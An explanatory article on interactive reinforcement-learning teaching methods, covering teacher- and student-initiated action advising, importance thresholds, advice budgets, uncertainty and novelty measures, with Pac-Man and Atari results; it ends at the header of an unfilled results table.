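# Interactive Teaching Strategies for Training Agents from Human Guidance

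## How an agent learns with a teacher present

In interactive teaching, an artificial agent learns a task by trial and error while a teacher, either a person or an already trained program, sometimes tells it which action to take. The main practical difficulty is that the teacher cannot watch the agent constantly. A person helping to train a robot or a self-driving car gets tired, and a self-driving car is much less useful if someone must always pay attention to it. Even a program may be unable to follow everything, because sending it a description of every situation the agent meets can require too much communication.

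*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the learning agent, called the student, decide when to call for the teacher's attention, and that the teacher then decide whether to advise. In the paper's tests on the arcade game Pac-Man, the student learned about as well as it did under a teacher that watched every move. The teacher had to look at about a tenth fewer situations, though over a longer period.

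### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the numerical results of its own actions, without a list of correct answers. At each step the agent observes the state, which is the information it has about its environment, and takes an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a number called the environment reward. In the game Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze while four ghosts chase it. The state covers the positions of the character, the ghosts and the remaining food, and the actions are the moves up, down, left and right. The reward is 10 points for a food pellet, 50 for a power pellet, which makes the ghosts edible for a short time, and 200 for eating a ghost. One run of the game, called an episode, ends when a ghost catches the character or after 2,000 steps. A policy is a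 rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward over the long run.

The reward for a single move is a poor guide to whether the move was good. A step toward a power pellet may earn nothing at once and several hundred points ten moves later. Many methods therefore have the agent keep a Q-value for each pair of state and action, which is its estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest one. (The gap between the highest and lowest Q-value in a state also shows how much the choice matters there, which is useful to a teacher with little advice to give.)

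At the start, though, the Q-values are guesses, and an agent that always followed them might never find out that an action it rates low is good. So it has to explore by sometimes taking an action other than the one it rates highest. In a common scheme, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-rated action the rest of the time. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, set ε to 0.05 in their Pac-Man experiments.

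An agent that moves at random is slow to find good behaviour. In the same version of Pac-Man, an agent that moved at random earned an average of 250 points per episode, while the best trained agents reached about 3,800. In *Agents Teaching Agents*, a survey of the field, Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020) describe the large amount of experience that reinforcement learning can require as the main challenge in applying it. A teacher can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs.

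### The Sarsa update

Amir and colleagues trained their students with a version of Sarsa, a standard algorithm for learning Q-values. After each step the agent makes this correction:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the environment reward that followed, s′ the next state and a′ the action the agent takes there. The name SARSA comes from this sequence of state, action, reward, state, action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. The sum r + γQ(s′,a′) is a fresh estimate of the value of action a, combining the reward received with the discounted value of the next action. The bracketed term is the difference between this estimate and the old one, and the agent moves the old estimate by a fraction α of that difference.

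Suppose Pac-Man goes left at some junction for the first time, and the Q-value of that move is still 0. The move eats a food pellet, so r = 10. In the next state the agent chooses an action whose Q-value is 20. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the update is

Q(s,a) ← 0 + 0.5 × [10 + 0.9 × 20 − 0] = 0.5 × 28 = 14.

If the same step were repeated with the same numbers, the value would rise from 14 to 21, then to 24.5, approaching 28. In practice, the agent is also correcting the next Q-value, so that number changes too. These corrections let a distant reward affect, step by step, the values of the moves that led to it. Sarsa(λ), the version used in the Pac-Man experiments, speeds this up by also applying part of each correction to earlier moves, with a smaller share for moves further back.

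Those experiments used far smaller corrections than the example, with α = 0.001, and gave later rewards much more weight, with γ = 0.999. The maze has 1,293 distinct locations, and the combinations of figure, ghosts and food are far too many to list in a table of Q-values. The programs therefore compute each Q-value as a weighted sum of features of the state and action (the distance to the nearest food pellet after the move would be one such feature). Learning adjusts the weights, so a single correction shifts the Q-values of many similar states, including states the agent has never visited.

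### Action advice

In action advice, the teacher names the action the student should take now, and the student takes it. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), the student takes the advised action if advice has arrived. Otherwise, it takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value the rest of the time.

Whether the teacher advised an action or the student chose it, the student receives the environment reward and makes its usual update. The teacher's advice adds nothing to the reward r. Torrey and Taylor compare advice to "a particularly lucky form of exploration".

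At the junction from the example, let's say the student's Q-values are 5 for going right and 0 for going left. Without advice, it would go right, apart from the occasional random move. The teacher advises left, the student goes left and eats the pellet, and the Q-value of that move rises to 14. The next time it reaches the junction, the student goes left without help. If the advice is poor, and going left instead leads to an empty corridor with no reward and a next Q-value of only 2, the update gives 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.9. This is still below 5, so the student goes back to turning right. It lost some points by following the bad advice once, but its own experience limits the lasting damage. Frequent bad advice can do more damage because the student obeys each time. In the simulations of *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), a mistaken teacher always names the worst available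 action, so every error does harm.

High starting Q-values can delay the student from repeating a move the teacher recommended. If every action began at 100 instead of 0, following the same good advice would lower the value of going left to 100 + 0.5 × (28 − 100) = 64. Untried actions would stay at 100, so the student would try all of them before going left again. Torrey and Taylor ran into this problem, so they gave their students low starting values.

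Value alignment means making an agent pursue what people want, including what its reward function leaves out. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward function would need an exhaustive list of the behaviours people care about, with a weight for each. The action advice described here helps the student earn more reward without changing its reward function.

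### What the teacher and student must share

For advice to work, the teacher and the student need a common set of actions, but not the same learning algorithm or view of the state. For example, a passenger who sees a wet road and a cyclist can tell the car to brake, even though the car's program works from sensor readings the passenger could not interpret, because "brake" refers to the same action for both.

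Torrey and Taylor gave their Pac-Man agents two different descriptions of the game. One used 16 features that count objects at various distances, and the other used 7 carefully designed features based on distance. Agents with the 7 features ended up playing much better. Teachers of each type could still speed up the learning of students of the other type under at least some of the advising methods, and students with the 7 features eventually outscored their 16-feature teachers.

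*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) describes a program that gives hints to human players. The program cannot transfer its Q-values to a player, but it can suggest a move. They note that a teacher's Q-value for an action is accurate only if the student follows the teacher's policy afterward, but a student usually returns to its own policy after one piece of advice. A far-sighted teacher can therefore suggest a move that helps a short-sighted player only if the player knows the rest of the plan. To address this, they look for teachers whose advice is good on average, whatever the student does next.

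People can also help an agent without giving advice. In learning from demonstration, an expert performs the task and the agent infers a policy from the examples, in some versions without any environment reward. In reward shaping, a person sends positive or negative signals about the agent's behaviour. This is easier for the person, who can recognise a bad move without knowing the best one, but the agent still has to find the better move itself. In action critiquing, the agent practises alone and an expert marks its actions at the end of the session, too late to prevent the mistakes made in it. Action advice comes before the agent acts, and the agent keeps learning from the environment reward throughout.

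### From Clouse to Amir and colleagues

Combining a teacher with reinforcement learning is older than most of the field's current methods. Jeffery Clouse and Paul Utgoff published *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* in 1992, and four years later Clouse completed a doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. In Clouse's scheme, a form of student-initiated advising, the student asks the teacher for advice when its confidence in a state is low, judging its confidence from the spread of its Q-values.

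In Torrey and Taylor's 2013 work on teacher-initiated advising, the teacher watches every state the student meets and decides when to give advice, up to a fixed number of times. Their teachers were programs that had already mastered the task, and they hoped such programs might one day teach people, such as the buyers of a new computer game. A program can easily watch every state of a simulated game, so they could assume that the teacher was always watching.

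In 2016, Ofra Amir and Barbara Grosz of Harvard University and Ece Kamar and Andrey Kolobov of Microsoft Research studied how a student and a teacher can together find the right moments for advice when the teacher is not watching all the time. They proposed jointly-initiated advising, in which the student requests the teacher's attention and the teacher then decides whether to give advice. The teacher in their experiments was a trained program with a fixed policy, so the study measures how much attention a method would require from a person, but not how well a person would provide it. Silva and colleagues note that many methods still assume a teacher who observes the whole of training, and their overview lists only two papers on when a teacher should observe, one of them the 2016 study.

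Researchers have since extended action advice to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the Q-values, as *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) describes. Work on language models now uses the same vocabulary. In *When and What to Teach* (2026), a student program attempts tasks on websites and may call on a stronger teacher model a limited number of times after failures. The teacher then carries out the whole task, and the student learns from the differences between the two attempts. Researchers also still use advice about single actions, often from a simulated teacher. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), for example, uses advisors with a set frequency of 0.5 and an accuracy of either 90 or 100 percent.

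### Advice budget and attention

The advice budget is the maximum number of times the teacher may give advice. Fachantidis and colleagues define it so that the teacher can name an action or stay silent at each step while budget remains, and can only stay silent once it reaches zero. Torrey and Taylor introduced their limit mainly with human students in mind, because people have limited patience for being told what to do. Some settings also restrict communication, and too much advice from a teacher very different from its student could even hinder the student.

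An advice budget does little to reduce the teacher's effort. In one of the 2013 Pac-Man experiments, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in a single well-played episode. The most effective method spread them over 100 episodes, and the teacher had to follow the game throughout to decide when to give advice. This monitoring effort is called attention. Amir and colleagues measure it by the number of states the teacher has to assess and by how long the teacher is needed, up to the last state it assesses.

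The measure that matters depends on the setting. A person who helps an autonomous car improve is in the car whenever it drives, so it makes little difference whether the teaching lasts a week or a year. But that person may not be watching the road, so each request to assess the situation takes effort, and giving advice takes even more effort if it means taking the wheel. The aim here is to keep both the number of states the driver must assess and the number of interventions low.

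An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot is in the opposite position from the driver. The expert is already watching the robot, so assessing one more state adds little work, while another day in the laboratory adds a lot. A method that asked for 200 glances over three months would suit the driver, but the expert would rather make 2,000 judgements in an afternoon. For this reason, Amir and colleagues set no fixed limit on attention and compared teaching strategies on both the attention and the training time they required.

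## How a teacher chooses when to advise

A student agent that trains on Pac-Man for 1,000 episodes meets hundreds of thousands of states. A teacher with 1,000 pieces of advice can help in only a small fraction of them, so it has to choose which. Torrey and Taylor doubted that anyone could calculate the best choice except in the simplest tasks, so they proposed four rules of thumb and compared them in experiments.

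### State importance

Games have calm moments, when any move will do, and tense ones, when a single move can win or lose the game. Torrey and Taylor put a number on this with the teacher's Q-values. They define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

which is the gap between the best and the worst action available in that state. In an empty corridor, the teacher's Q-values for going left and right might be 1,500 and 1,490, so the importance is 10. With a ghost approaching from the right they might be 1,500 and 1,100, and the importance is 400.

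Clouse had applied the same formula to the student's Q-values. A teacher's Q-values come from completed training, so they are a better guide to which states matter. They are most useful in tasks where a wrong move does lasting harm. Amir and colleagues expect the measure to work poorly where an agent can easily undo its mistakes, such as when a robot mapping new territory can turn back.

### Four rules for spending advice

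Under Early Advising, the teacher gives advice in every state until the budget runs out, on the reasoning that a student knows least at the beginning. The teacher has to see the student's state but doesn't need a measure of importance. Torrey and Taylor used this rule as their baseline.

Under Advise Important, also called importance advising, the teacher computes I(s) in each state and advises only if I(s) reaches a threshold t. If t is 0, every state qualifies and the rule is the same as Early Advising. If t is too high, the teacher may never use its budget. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, saw this happen in Pac-Man, where students taught with a threshold of 250 did little better than students without a teacher.

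A teacher using Advise Important still wastes advice when the student was already about to make the right move. Correct Important, which Torrey and Taylor called mistake correcting, avoids this by having the student announce each action before taking it. The teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the announced action differs from its own choice. This requires an extra message from the student at every step, and some students cannot send one. Fachantidis and colleagues point out that nobody playing a fast game could announce each move in advance. Torrey and Taylor treated Correct Important as an upper bound on what a teacher could achieve.

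In Predictive Advising, the teacher predicts the student's next action instead of having the student announce it. After each episode, the teacher trains a classifier on the states it saw and the actions the student chose in them. It then applies the Correct Important test to the predicted action. A wrong prediction can make the teacher waste advice on a mistake the student was not going to make, or miss a chance to correct a real one. Prediction is difficult because the student's policy keeps changing, some of its moves are random, and it may use different features from the teacher's. Amir and colleagues left this rule out of their study because they did not want to assume that a human teacher would build such a model.

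### An example with three actions

Suppose the teacher's Q-values in some state are 900 for going up, 880 for going left and 640 for going right, and the threshold is 200. The importance is 900 − 640 = 260, so the state counts as important. A teacher using Early Advising or Advise Important will tell the student to go up, whatever the student intends to do. A teacher using Correct Important will tell the student to go up only if it intends to go left or right.

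By the teacher's estimates, correcting a student that was about to go right saves 260 points. Correcting one that was about to go left saves only 20 but uses the same amount of budget. The teacher can also withhold advice that would have helped. In a state with Q-values of 900, 730 and 720, the importance is 180, which is below the threshold, so the teacher does nothing even if the student intends the worst action and will lose 180 points.

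I(s) can overstate the value of a correction because it depends on the worst available action, not the one the student intends. The value of a correction is max Q(s,a) minus the Q-value of the intended action, which equals I(s) only if the student intends the worst action. Fachantidis and colleagues therefore describe the importance measure as pessimistic. A teacher using Correct Important already knows the intended action and has a Q-value for it, so it could calculate the correction's value without another message from the student. Some recent work on language-model advisers makes a similar comparison. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner follows a suggestion only if the suggestion's estimated value is at least that of the action the learner had proposed.

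Because I(s) uses only the highest and lowest Q-values, Taylor and colleagues also tried two measures that include the actions in between, namely the variance of the Q-values and their average absolute distance from the mean. They found no significant difference from the original measure in Pac-Man. Neither alternative solves the problem in the example. A state with Q-values of 900, 660 and 640 has the same range, variance and average deviation as the state with 900, 880 and 640, even though both wrong actions are much worse than the best one in the first state and only one is in the second.

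A teacher can also consider how much the student has already learned. In *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks* (Torrey and Taylor, 2012), the teacher advises with a probability that depends on how often the teacher and student have each updated their Q-values in the current state. If the teacher has made 40 updates there and the student 10, the probability in the simplest version is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75, subject to a cap that falls over time. In a maze, this worked about as well as advising with the same probability everywhere, with about a hundredth of the advice. However, the teacher has to know the student's update counts, whereas the 2013 rules require no access to the student's internal workings.

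### The Pac-Man and Mountain Car tests

Torrey and Taylor tested the four rules in two tasks. In their version of Pac-Man, the ghosts chase the player 80 percent of the time and otherwise move at random. A perfect game would earn 5,600 points. The 16-feature agents learn to eat most of the pellets and an occasional ghost, and they average 2,600 points. The 7-feature agents score about 1,200 points more because they catch more ghosts.

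Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a car starts at the bottom of a valley and must reach the top of a hill. Its motor is too weak to climb straight up, so the agent has to rock the car back and forth to build momentum. The agent can accelerate in either direction or not at all, and it receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal or 500 steps have passed. A good agent needs about 150 steps. No single move wins or loses an episode, so important states stand out less than in Pac-Man. The advice budget was 100, compared with 1,000 in Pac-Man.

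For each combination of learning algorithm and features, Torrey and Taylor trained several agents and made the best one a teacher. They averaged at least 30 independent runs for each learning curve. Every few episodes, they paused training and measured the student's performance over at least 30 further episodes without advice, exploration or learning, so the scores reflect only what the student knew. They compared the rules by the area under the learning curves, which is larger if a student learns faster.

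The three rules that use a threshold were each tested at ten values with each teacher, and the best result was reported. Early Advising has no threshold to adjust, so part of any small advantage over it could come from picking the best of ten results.

### Which rules worked best

In Pac-Man, when the teacher and student both used 16 features, the student learned faster with any of the four rules than with no advice. Correct Important and Predictive Advising did best, with no significant difference between them, followed by Advise Important and then Early Advising. When the teacher and student both used 7 features, Correct Important did clearly better than Predictive Advising, Advise Important came third, and Early Advising did no better than no advice.

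Timing explains part of the difference between the two kinds of student. The 16-feature students had a simpler policy to learn and gained most from advice at the start, so their best teachers gave most of it within the first 10 episodes. The 7-feature students did better when the advice lasted longer. Their best teachers spread it over 20 episodes with Advise Important, 60 with Predictive Advising and 100 with Correct Important.

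The teachers predicted the student's action correctly 79 percent of the time when both had 16 features and 86 percent when both had 7. Predictive Advising matched Correct Important only in the 16-feature case, even though the predictions were worse there, because those students benefited from almost any advice and errors harmed them less. When a 7-feature teacher advised a 16-feature student, it predicted the student's moves correctly only 61 percent of the time, and Predictive Advising performed slightly worse than Advise Important.

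In Mountain Car, the classifier predicted correctly about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. It had more than a thousand features but only a few hundred examples, all from the latest episode. Older examples would have reflected a policy the student no longer followed. Correct Important and Advise Important did slightly better than the other rules in this task, and Predictive Advising did about as well as Early Advising in several comparisons.

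Only Correct Important and Predictive Advising sped up learning significantly when 16-feature teachers advised 7-feature Pac-Man students that later outscored them. These teachers did best when they used their advice quickly, before the students overtook them.

### Teachers that learn when to advise

All the threshold rules need tuning for each pair of teacher and student. The best threshold for Pac-Man teachers ranged from 20 to 250 in Torrey and Taylor's experiments. A teacher could instead learn from experience when advice helps the student.

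*Teacher-Student Framework* (Zimmer, Viappiani and Weng, 2014) treats teaching itself as a reinforcement learning task. The teacher has two actions, advising and not advising. Its state consists of the student's state and intended action, the remaining budget, and the number of the student's current training episode. Its reward is based on the student's reward, with a bonus when the student reaches the goal in few steps. In Mountain Car, this teacher outperformed Torrey and Taylor's rules.

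The bonus suits a task like Mountain Car, where reaching the goal sooner is always better, but it would have to change for other tasks. Training is also slow, because the teacher has to follow a student's entire course of learning to complete one episode of its own. Fachantidis and colleagues designed Q-Teaching to avoid both problems. The teacher receives a reward only when it gives advice, equal to the gap between the Q-value of the advised action and that of a comparison action. A training session can therefore end as soon as the budget runs out.

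The method has two versions. In the first, the comparison action is the worst one available, so the teacher's reward is the importance of the state. In the second, the comparison action is the one the student intended to take. With the example's Q-values of 900, 880 and 640, a teacher that corrects a student about to choose the 880 action receives a reward of 260 in the first version and 20 in the second.

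Fachantidis and colleagues compared these methods in Pac-Man, with the same source of advice for all the teachers. The table gives the student's average score per episode over 30 runs of 1,000 training episodes each.

| Teaching method | Teacher knows the intended action | 16-feature student | 7-feature student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | – | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| Early Advising | no | 1,910 | 3,113 |
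| Advise Important | no | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Q-Teaching, worst-action version | no | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Q-Teaching, worst-action version | yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
| Q-Teaching, intended-action version | yes | 2,062 | 3,222 |
| Zimmer and colleagues' method | yes | 2,145 | 3,218 |
| Correct Important | yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |

Zimmer and colleagues' method, which learns when to advise, gave the best result with 16-feature students, but with 7-feature students the hand-tuned Correct Important rule was significantly better than every learned policy. For these students, knowing the student's announced action helped more than the importance threshold did. Correct Important, which uses the announcement, averaged 268 points more than Advise Important, while adding the threshold to Early Advising raised the average by only 49 points.

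The intended-action version of Q-Teaching measures the value of a correction more exactly but did slightly worse than the worst-action version. Fachantidis and colleagues attribute this to a reward that shifts with the student's policy, and they think the teacher would need more training and better information about the student's progress. Each teacher trained for 500 sessions, which meant observing 500,000 student episodes with Zimmer and colleagues' method and roughly 9,000 to 21,000 with Q-Teaching. The rules with fixed thresholds require no such training, but someone has to find a good threshold.

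*AdviSD* (2026) applies a learned advising policy to language models. An adviser model reads the conversation before each of another model's responses and either writes advice or abstains. The adviser learns partly from a score for the whole task. The model it advises has fixed parameters, so unlike a Pac-Man student, it does not learn from the advice.

### Good players and good teachers

The choice of teacher matters as well as the timing of its advice. Fachantidis and colleagues suspected that a consistent player might make a better teacher than an erratic one with a higher score, because students follow their own policy between pieces of advice.

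They measured consistency with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of an agent's scores divided by their average, so a lower value means more consistent scores. In their first experiment, they trained six Pac-Man teachers that differed mainly in how much weight they gave to later rewards. Each teacher then gave one piece of advice every four steps, up to 1,000 pieces, so differences in timing could not affect the result.

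The two most helpful teachers across all the students averaged only 2,608 and 2,493 points, each with a coefficient of 0.28. One of them had learned to maximise its average reward per step and was the weakest player of the six. The best player averaged 3,634 points, with a coefficient of 0.33, but was a less helpful teacher than these two. At the other extreme, a short-sighted teacher with a coefficient of 0.47 made an equally short-sighted student significantly worse than it would have been alone.

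A second experiment used 30 teachers with identical settings, whose policies differed only because of chance events in training. Students of more consistent teachers tended to do better, with a correlation of −0.3 between the teacher's coefficient of variation and the student's score. The teacher's average score had an equally strong correlation with the student's score, at 0.3, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. The two measures overlap because the coefficient of variation is calculated by dividing by the average score. These results support considering a teacher's consistency alongside its score, but correlations of this size leave most of the variation in students' scores unexplained.

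### Effects on final performance

Zhan and Taylor (2015), in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains*, proved that a limited amount of advice cannot harm the performance a student eventually reaches if the student's learning algorithm would converge without a teacher. This is because a finite budget affects only a finite number of the student's steps. After the last piece of advice, the student is an ordinary learner with unusual starting values, and the standard convergence theorems hold for any starting values.

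The theorems have exact conditions. For a student that keeps its Q-values in a table, the task must have finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, and the student must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes α (the fraction by which each update corrects a Q-value) must also shrink at the right rate:

Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

The first sum ensures that the student can correct an error of any size. The second makes the corrections eventually small enough for the Q-values to settle. A step size of 1/k at the k-th update satisfies both conditions. The two conditions are enough for Q-learning, a relative of Sarsa that updates toward the value of the best next action instead of the one the agent takes. A Sarsa student must also explore less and less, so that in the limit it always takes the action with the highest Q-value, while still trying every action infinitely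 often.

If the student computes Q-values from weighted features, as in Pac-Man, the conditions are stricter. The features must be bounded and linearly independent, and the student's policy must lead to the same long-run distribution of states from any starting point. Q-learning also requires a condition relating how the features vary under the student's policy to how they vary under the highest-valued actions. For Sarsa, the policy must not change too abruptly when the weights change. Zhan and Taylor place related conditions on the teacher's advising policy.

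The same reasoning also rules out a lasting benefit. They state formally that finite advice "cannot improve" the final performance of an algorithm that converges. A teacher can still change how quickly the student reaches that performance and how many points it earns before then. This fits the Pac-Man results in which students outperformed their teachers, since a weak teacher with a limited budget does not cap what the student can learn.

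Zhan and Taylor tested the result with good, random and deliberately bad teachers, each with a budget of 1,000. In Pac-Man, students ended at 3,775 points per episode with the bad teacher, 3,767 without advice and 3,747 with the good teacher. Over the whole of training, however, the good teacher raised total reward by about 7 percent and the bad one lowered it by about 3 percent. The students used a fixed step size of 0.001, which violates the second condition on α because the sum of its squares is infinite. The experiment is therefore evidence that the result holds approximately even when the proof's conditions are not met.

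But convergence can take longer than people are willing to train. Taylor and colleagues tested this in a small battle from the strategy game StarCraft, where the student controls a soldier that can shoot from a distance against an enemy that can attack only at close range. The best policy is to shoot from behind a barrier, which earns about 20 points. Every step costs 0.3 points, so a soldier that avoids the enemy for a full 1,000-step episode loses 300, while one that walks to its death loses only about 15. After 50 pieces of advice from a poorly trained teacher, students settled on dying quickly. This was better than wandering around, but it made the winning policy much harder to discover, and the students had not recovered after 400 training episodes. Some agents also settle on dying quickly without a teacher, so the advice was not the only possible cause.

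### The cost of watching every state

Under all four of Torrey and Taylor's rules, the teacher must check each state the student meets until the budget runs out. Castagna (2025), in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise writes that in mistake correcting the teacher "constantly monitors the student". The learned policies also require this, since the teacher must see a state before it can decide to stay silent. The adviser in *AdviSD* also makes a new decision before every response.

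A teacher can avoid this by waiting for the student to fail, as the web system in *When and What to Teach* does. Waiting works when a failed attempt is harmless and easy to detect, but a driver who wants to prevent a crash has to step in earlier.

A teacher that advises more selectively has to watch the student for longer. In tests by Fachantidis and colleagues with 7-feature students, a teacher using Early Advising used up its advice budget within 2 episodes. With Advise Important this took 30 episodes, and with Correct Important, the most effective rule, it took 240. In Amir and colleagues' version of the test, a teacher using Correct Important had to assess about 72,000 states before it could stop watching.

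## How a student chooses when to ask

If the student decides when to ask, the teacher only has to look at the states the student asks about. But the student has to pick those states using the little it has learned so far. Amir and colleagues tested three rules for choosing them in Pac-Man.

### Three rules for asking

Under Ask Important, the student computes the importance of a state from its own Q-values and asks if the result is high:

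max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a) > 50

Ask Uncertain, which comes from Clouse's 1996 thesis, uses the same gap but has the student ask when it is small:

max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a) < 30

Ask Unfamiliar does not use Q-values. The student compares the current state with the states it has already visited, and asks if even the most similar one is far away:

distance(s, NN(s)) > average distance to the nearest neighbour

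NN(s), the nearest neighbour, is the visited state whose features are closest to those of s. The distance between two states is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their features. For example, if the current state has features (0.9, 0.2) and its nearest neighbour has (0.5, 0.5), the distance is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. If the average is 0.3, the student asks. Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso used this measure in 2007 for agents that learn only from demonstrations.

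Ask Important and Ask Uncertain both depend on the gap between the student's highest and lowest Q-values in a state. A student using Ask Uncertain asks when the gap is below 30, and a student using Ask Important asks when it is above 50. If the Q-values are 50, 45 and 40, the gap is 10 and only the Ask Uncertain student asks. If they are 120, 90 and 40, the gap is 80 and only the Ask Important student asks. Neither asks when the gap is between 30 and 50.

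The rules conflict because a small gap between Q-values can mean two things, and the Q-values alone don't show which. A student that has passed through an empty corridor hundreds of times may have learned that every move there leads to about the same score. Its Q-values of 50, 45 and 40 are then correct, and advice would be wasted. A student that has hardly ever been in a state can have the same three Q-values even though one of the moves leads straight to a ghost, and advice could then save the episode.

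Both rules work worst for a beginner. If all Q-values start at 0, every gap is 0, so a student using Ask Uncertain asks everywhere and one using Ask Important never asks. In their main comparisons, Amir and colleagues let the student practise alone for 100 episodes before teaching began. Even after some practice, a student can miss an important state. When Pac-Man is close to both a ghost and a power pellet, a trained teacher's Q-values reflect that a wrong move may be fatal and the right one may earn 200 points, but a student that has never eaten a ghost has no reason to rate the move toward the pellet highly.

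Ask Important was the most useful of the three in Pac-Man when the teacher was also selective. Amir and colleagues expect the other two to do better where mistakes are easy to undo.

### Asking when several estimates disagree

A student that makes several estimates of each Q-value can tell a state it doesn't know from one where its choice of action matters little. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with a neural network that ends in several output layers, called heads, which each give their own Q-values. Training brings these values close together in states the student knows well, but they still differ in new states. The student asks for advice when they differ a lot. This difference measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience and shrinks as the student learns.

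A common measure of disagreement takes the variance of the estimates for each action and averages it over the A available actions:

u(s) = (1/A) Σ var(Q(s,a))

Suppose a network has three heads whose average Q-values are again 50 for going up, 45 for going left and 40 for going right. The table shows two sets of Q-values that would give these averages.

| Action | Heads that agree | Heads that disagree |
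| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 49, 50, 51 | 80, 50, 20 |
| Left | 44, 45, 46 | 15, 45, 75 |
| Right | 39, 40, 41 | 70, 40, 10 |
| Uncertainty u(s) | 0.67 | 600 |

Ask Uncertain would treat both cases the same way, but with the new measure, the student asks only in the second, where the first head favours going up and the third favours going left.

In a grid maze and the Atari game Pong, Da Silva and colleagues found that this method worked better than importance advising, advice in random states or no advice. But u(s) can be high even when all the heads agree on the best action. It would still be 600 if the three heads gave 80, 50 and 20 for going up, 75, 45 and 15 for going left, and 70, 40 and 10 for going right. The measure also doesn't show how serious a mistake would be.

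*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars that gives more weight to bad outcomes. The network's heads estimate a range of possible outcomes for each action, and the car compares their estimates of the worst ones. It also measures aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that training can't remove, but only for the action it intends to take, since that action determines whether the expert needs to step in.

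A student whose network lacks several heads can use a second network to measure uncertainty. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) trained a second network for this purpose alone, using the same data as the student. They ran it 100 times on each state, each time with a random fifth of its units switched off (dropout), and put the resulting Q-values into the formula for u(s). The student's own network stays unchanged, so it avoids the extra randomness from dropout, which can harm reinforcement learning.

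### Asking in states without earlier advice

A student that practises alone becomes more certain even if it settles on a bad policy, so it may ask very little of a teacher who arrives late. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, addressed this by having the student ask when its current state differs from those where it has already received advice, however often it has visited the current state.

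Their method uses two neural networks that start with different random weights. One of them, G, never changes. The other, Ĝ, learns to reproduce the output of G, but only for states in which the student has received advice. The novelty of a state is the remaining error:

n(s) = ‖Ĝ(s) − G(s)‖²

The student asks with probability n(s)/η, up to a maximum of 1, where n(s) is the error for state s and η is a threshold. In the grid maze, η was 0.001, so an error of 0.0004 gave a 40 percent chance of asking. Each piece of advice lowers the error for that state and similar ones, so the student gradually stops asking there.

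In this maze, the student had 50 steps to reach a goal without falling into a pit, and one action in ten was replaced by a random one. Training lasted 100,000 steps. When the teacher joined only after 25,000 steps, students that trained Ĝ only on advised states still benefited. Students that used the same novelty measure but trained Ĝ on every state they learned from failed to learn from the teacher, as did students that asked according to their uncertainty.

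Ilhan and colleagues also compared the methods in five simplified Atari games, with the teacher present from the start. Training lasted 1.5 million steps. The table compares the final scores with those under Early Advising, averaged over the five games.

| When the student asks | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 250,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | −35.0% | −33.0% |
| At random | +5.6% | +15.9% |
| When uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% |
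| In new states | +17.0% | +10.8% |
| In states unlike those already advised | +20.3% | +17.1% |

With the larger budget, asking at random did almost as well as the best method. Students that asked when uncertain learned fastest overall, although their final scores were lower. Ilhan and colleagues had tuned the thresholds for the smaller budget, and none of the methods accounts for the remaining budget. Too much advice can also slow a student down by giving it less experience with its own policy.

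The benefit of advice also varied widely between games. In Seaquest, the average final score rose from 5 without advice to 43 with the new method and the smaller budget. In Space Invaders, it rose only from 125 to 126.

### Reusing advice

In the methods so far, the student follows each piece of advice once. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* that performing an action once may not be enough to master it in a task with random events. They let the student choose between exploring, asking and repeating earlier advice. A student that keeps its Q-values in a table can also store advice in a table and look it up when the state returns. In an Atari game, the same screen may never come back, so the student has to recognise similar states.

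İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network to predict the teacher's advice. The student first asked for advice at every step until it had used its budget of 10,000 requests, about 0.3 percent of its training steps. The network then learned from these examples. In about half of the later episodes, the student replaced its random exploratory moves with the predicted advice when the network's uncertainty, estimated with dropout, was low.

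The table gives the results, averaged over three runs. A reuse counts as correct if the teacher would have advised the same action.

| Game | Times reused | Correct | Final score without advice | Advice used once | Advice reused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
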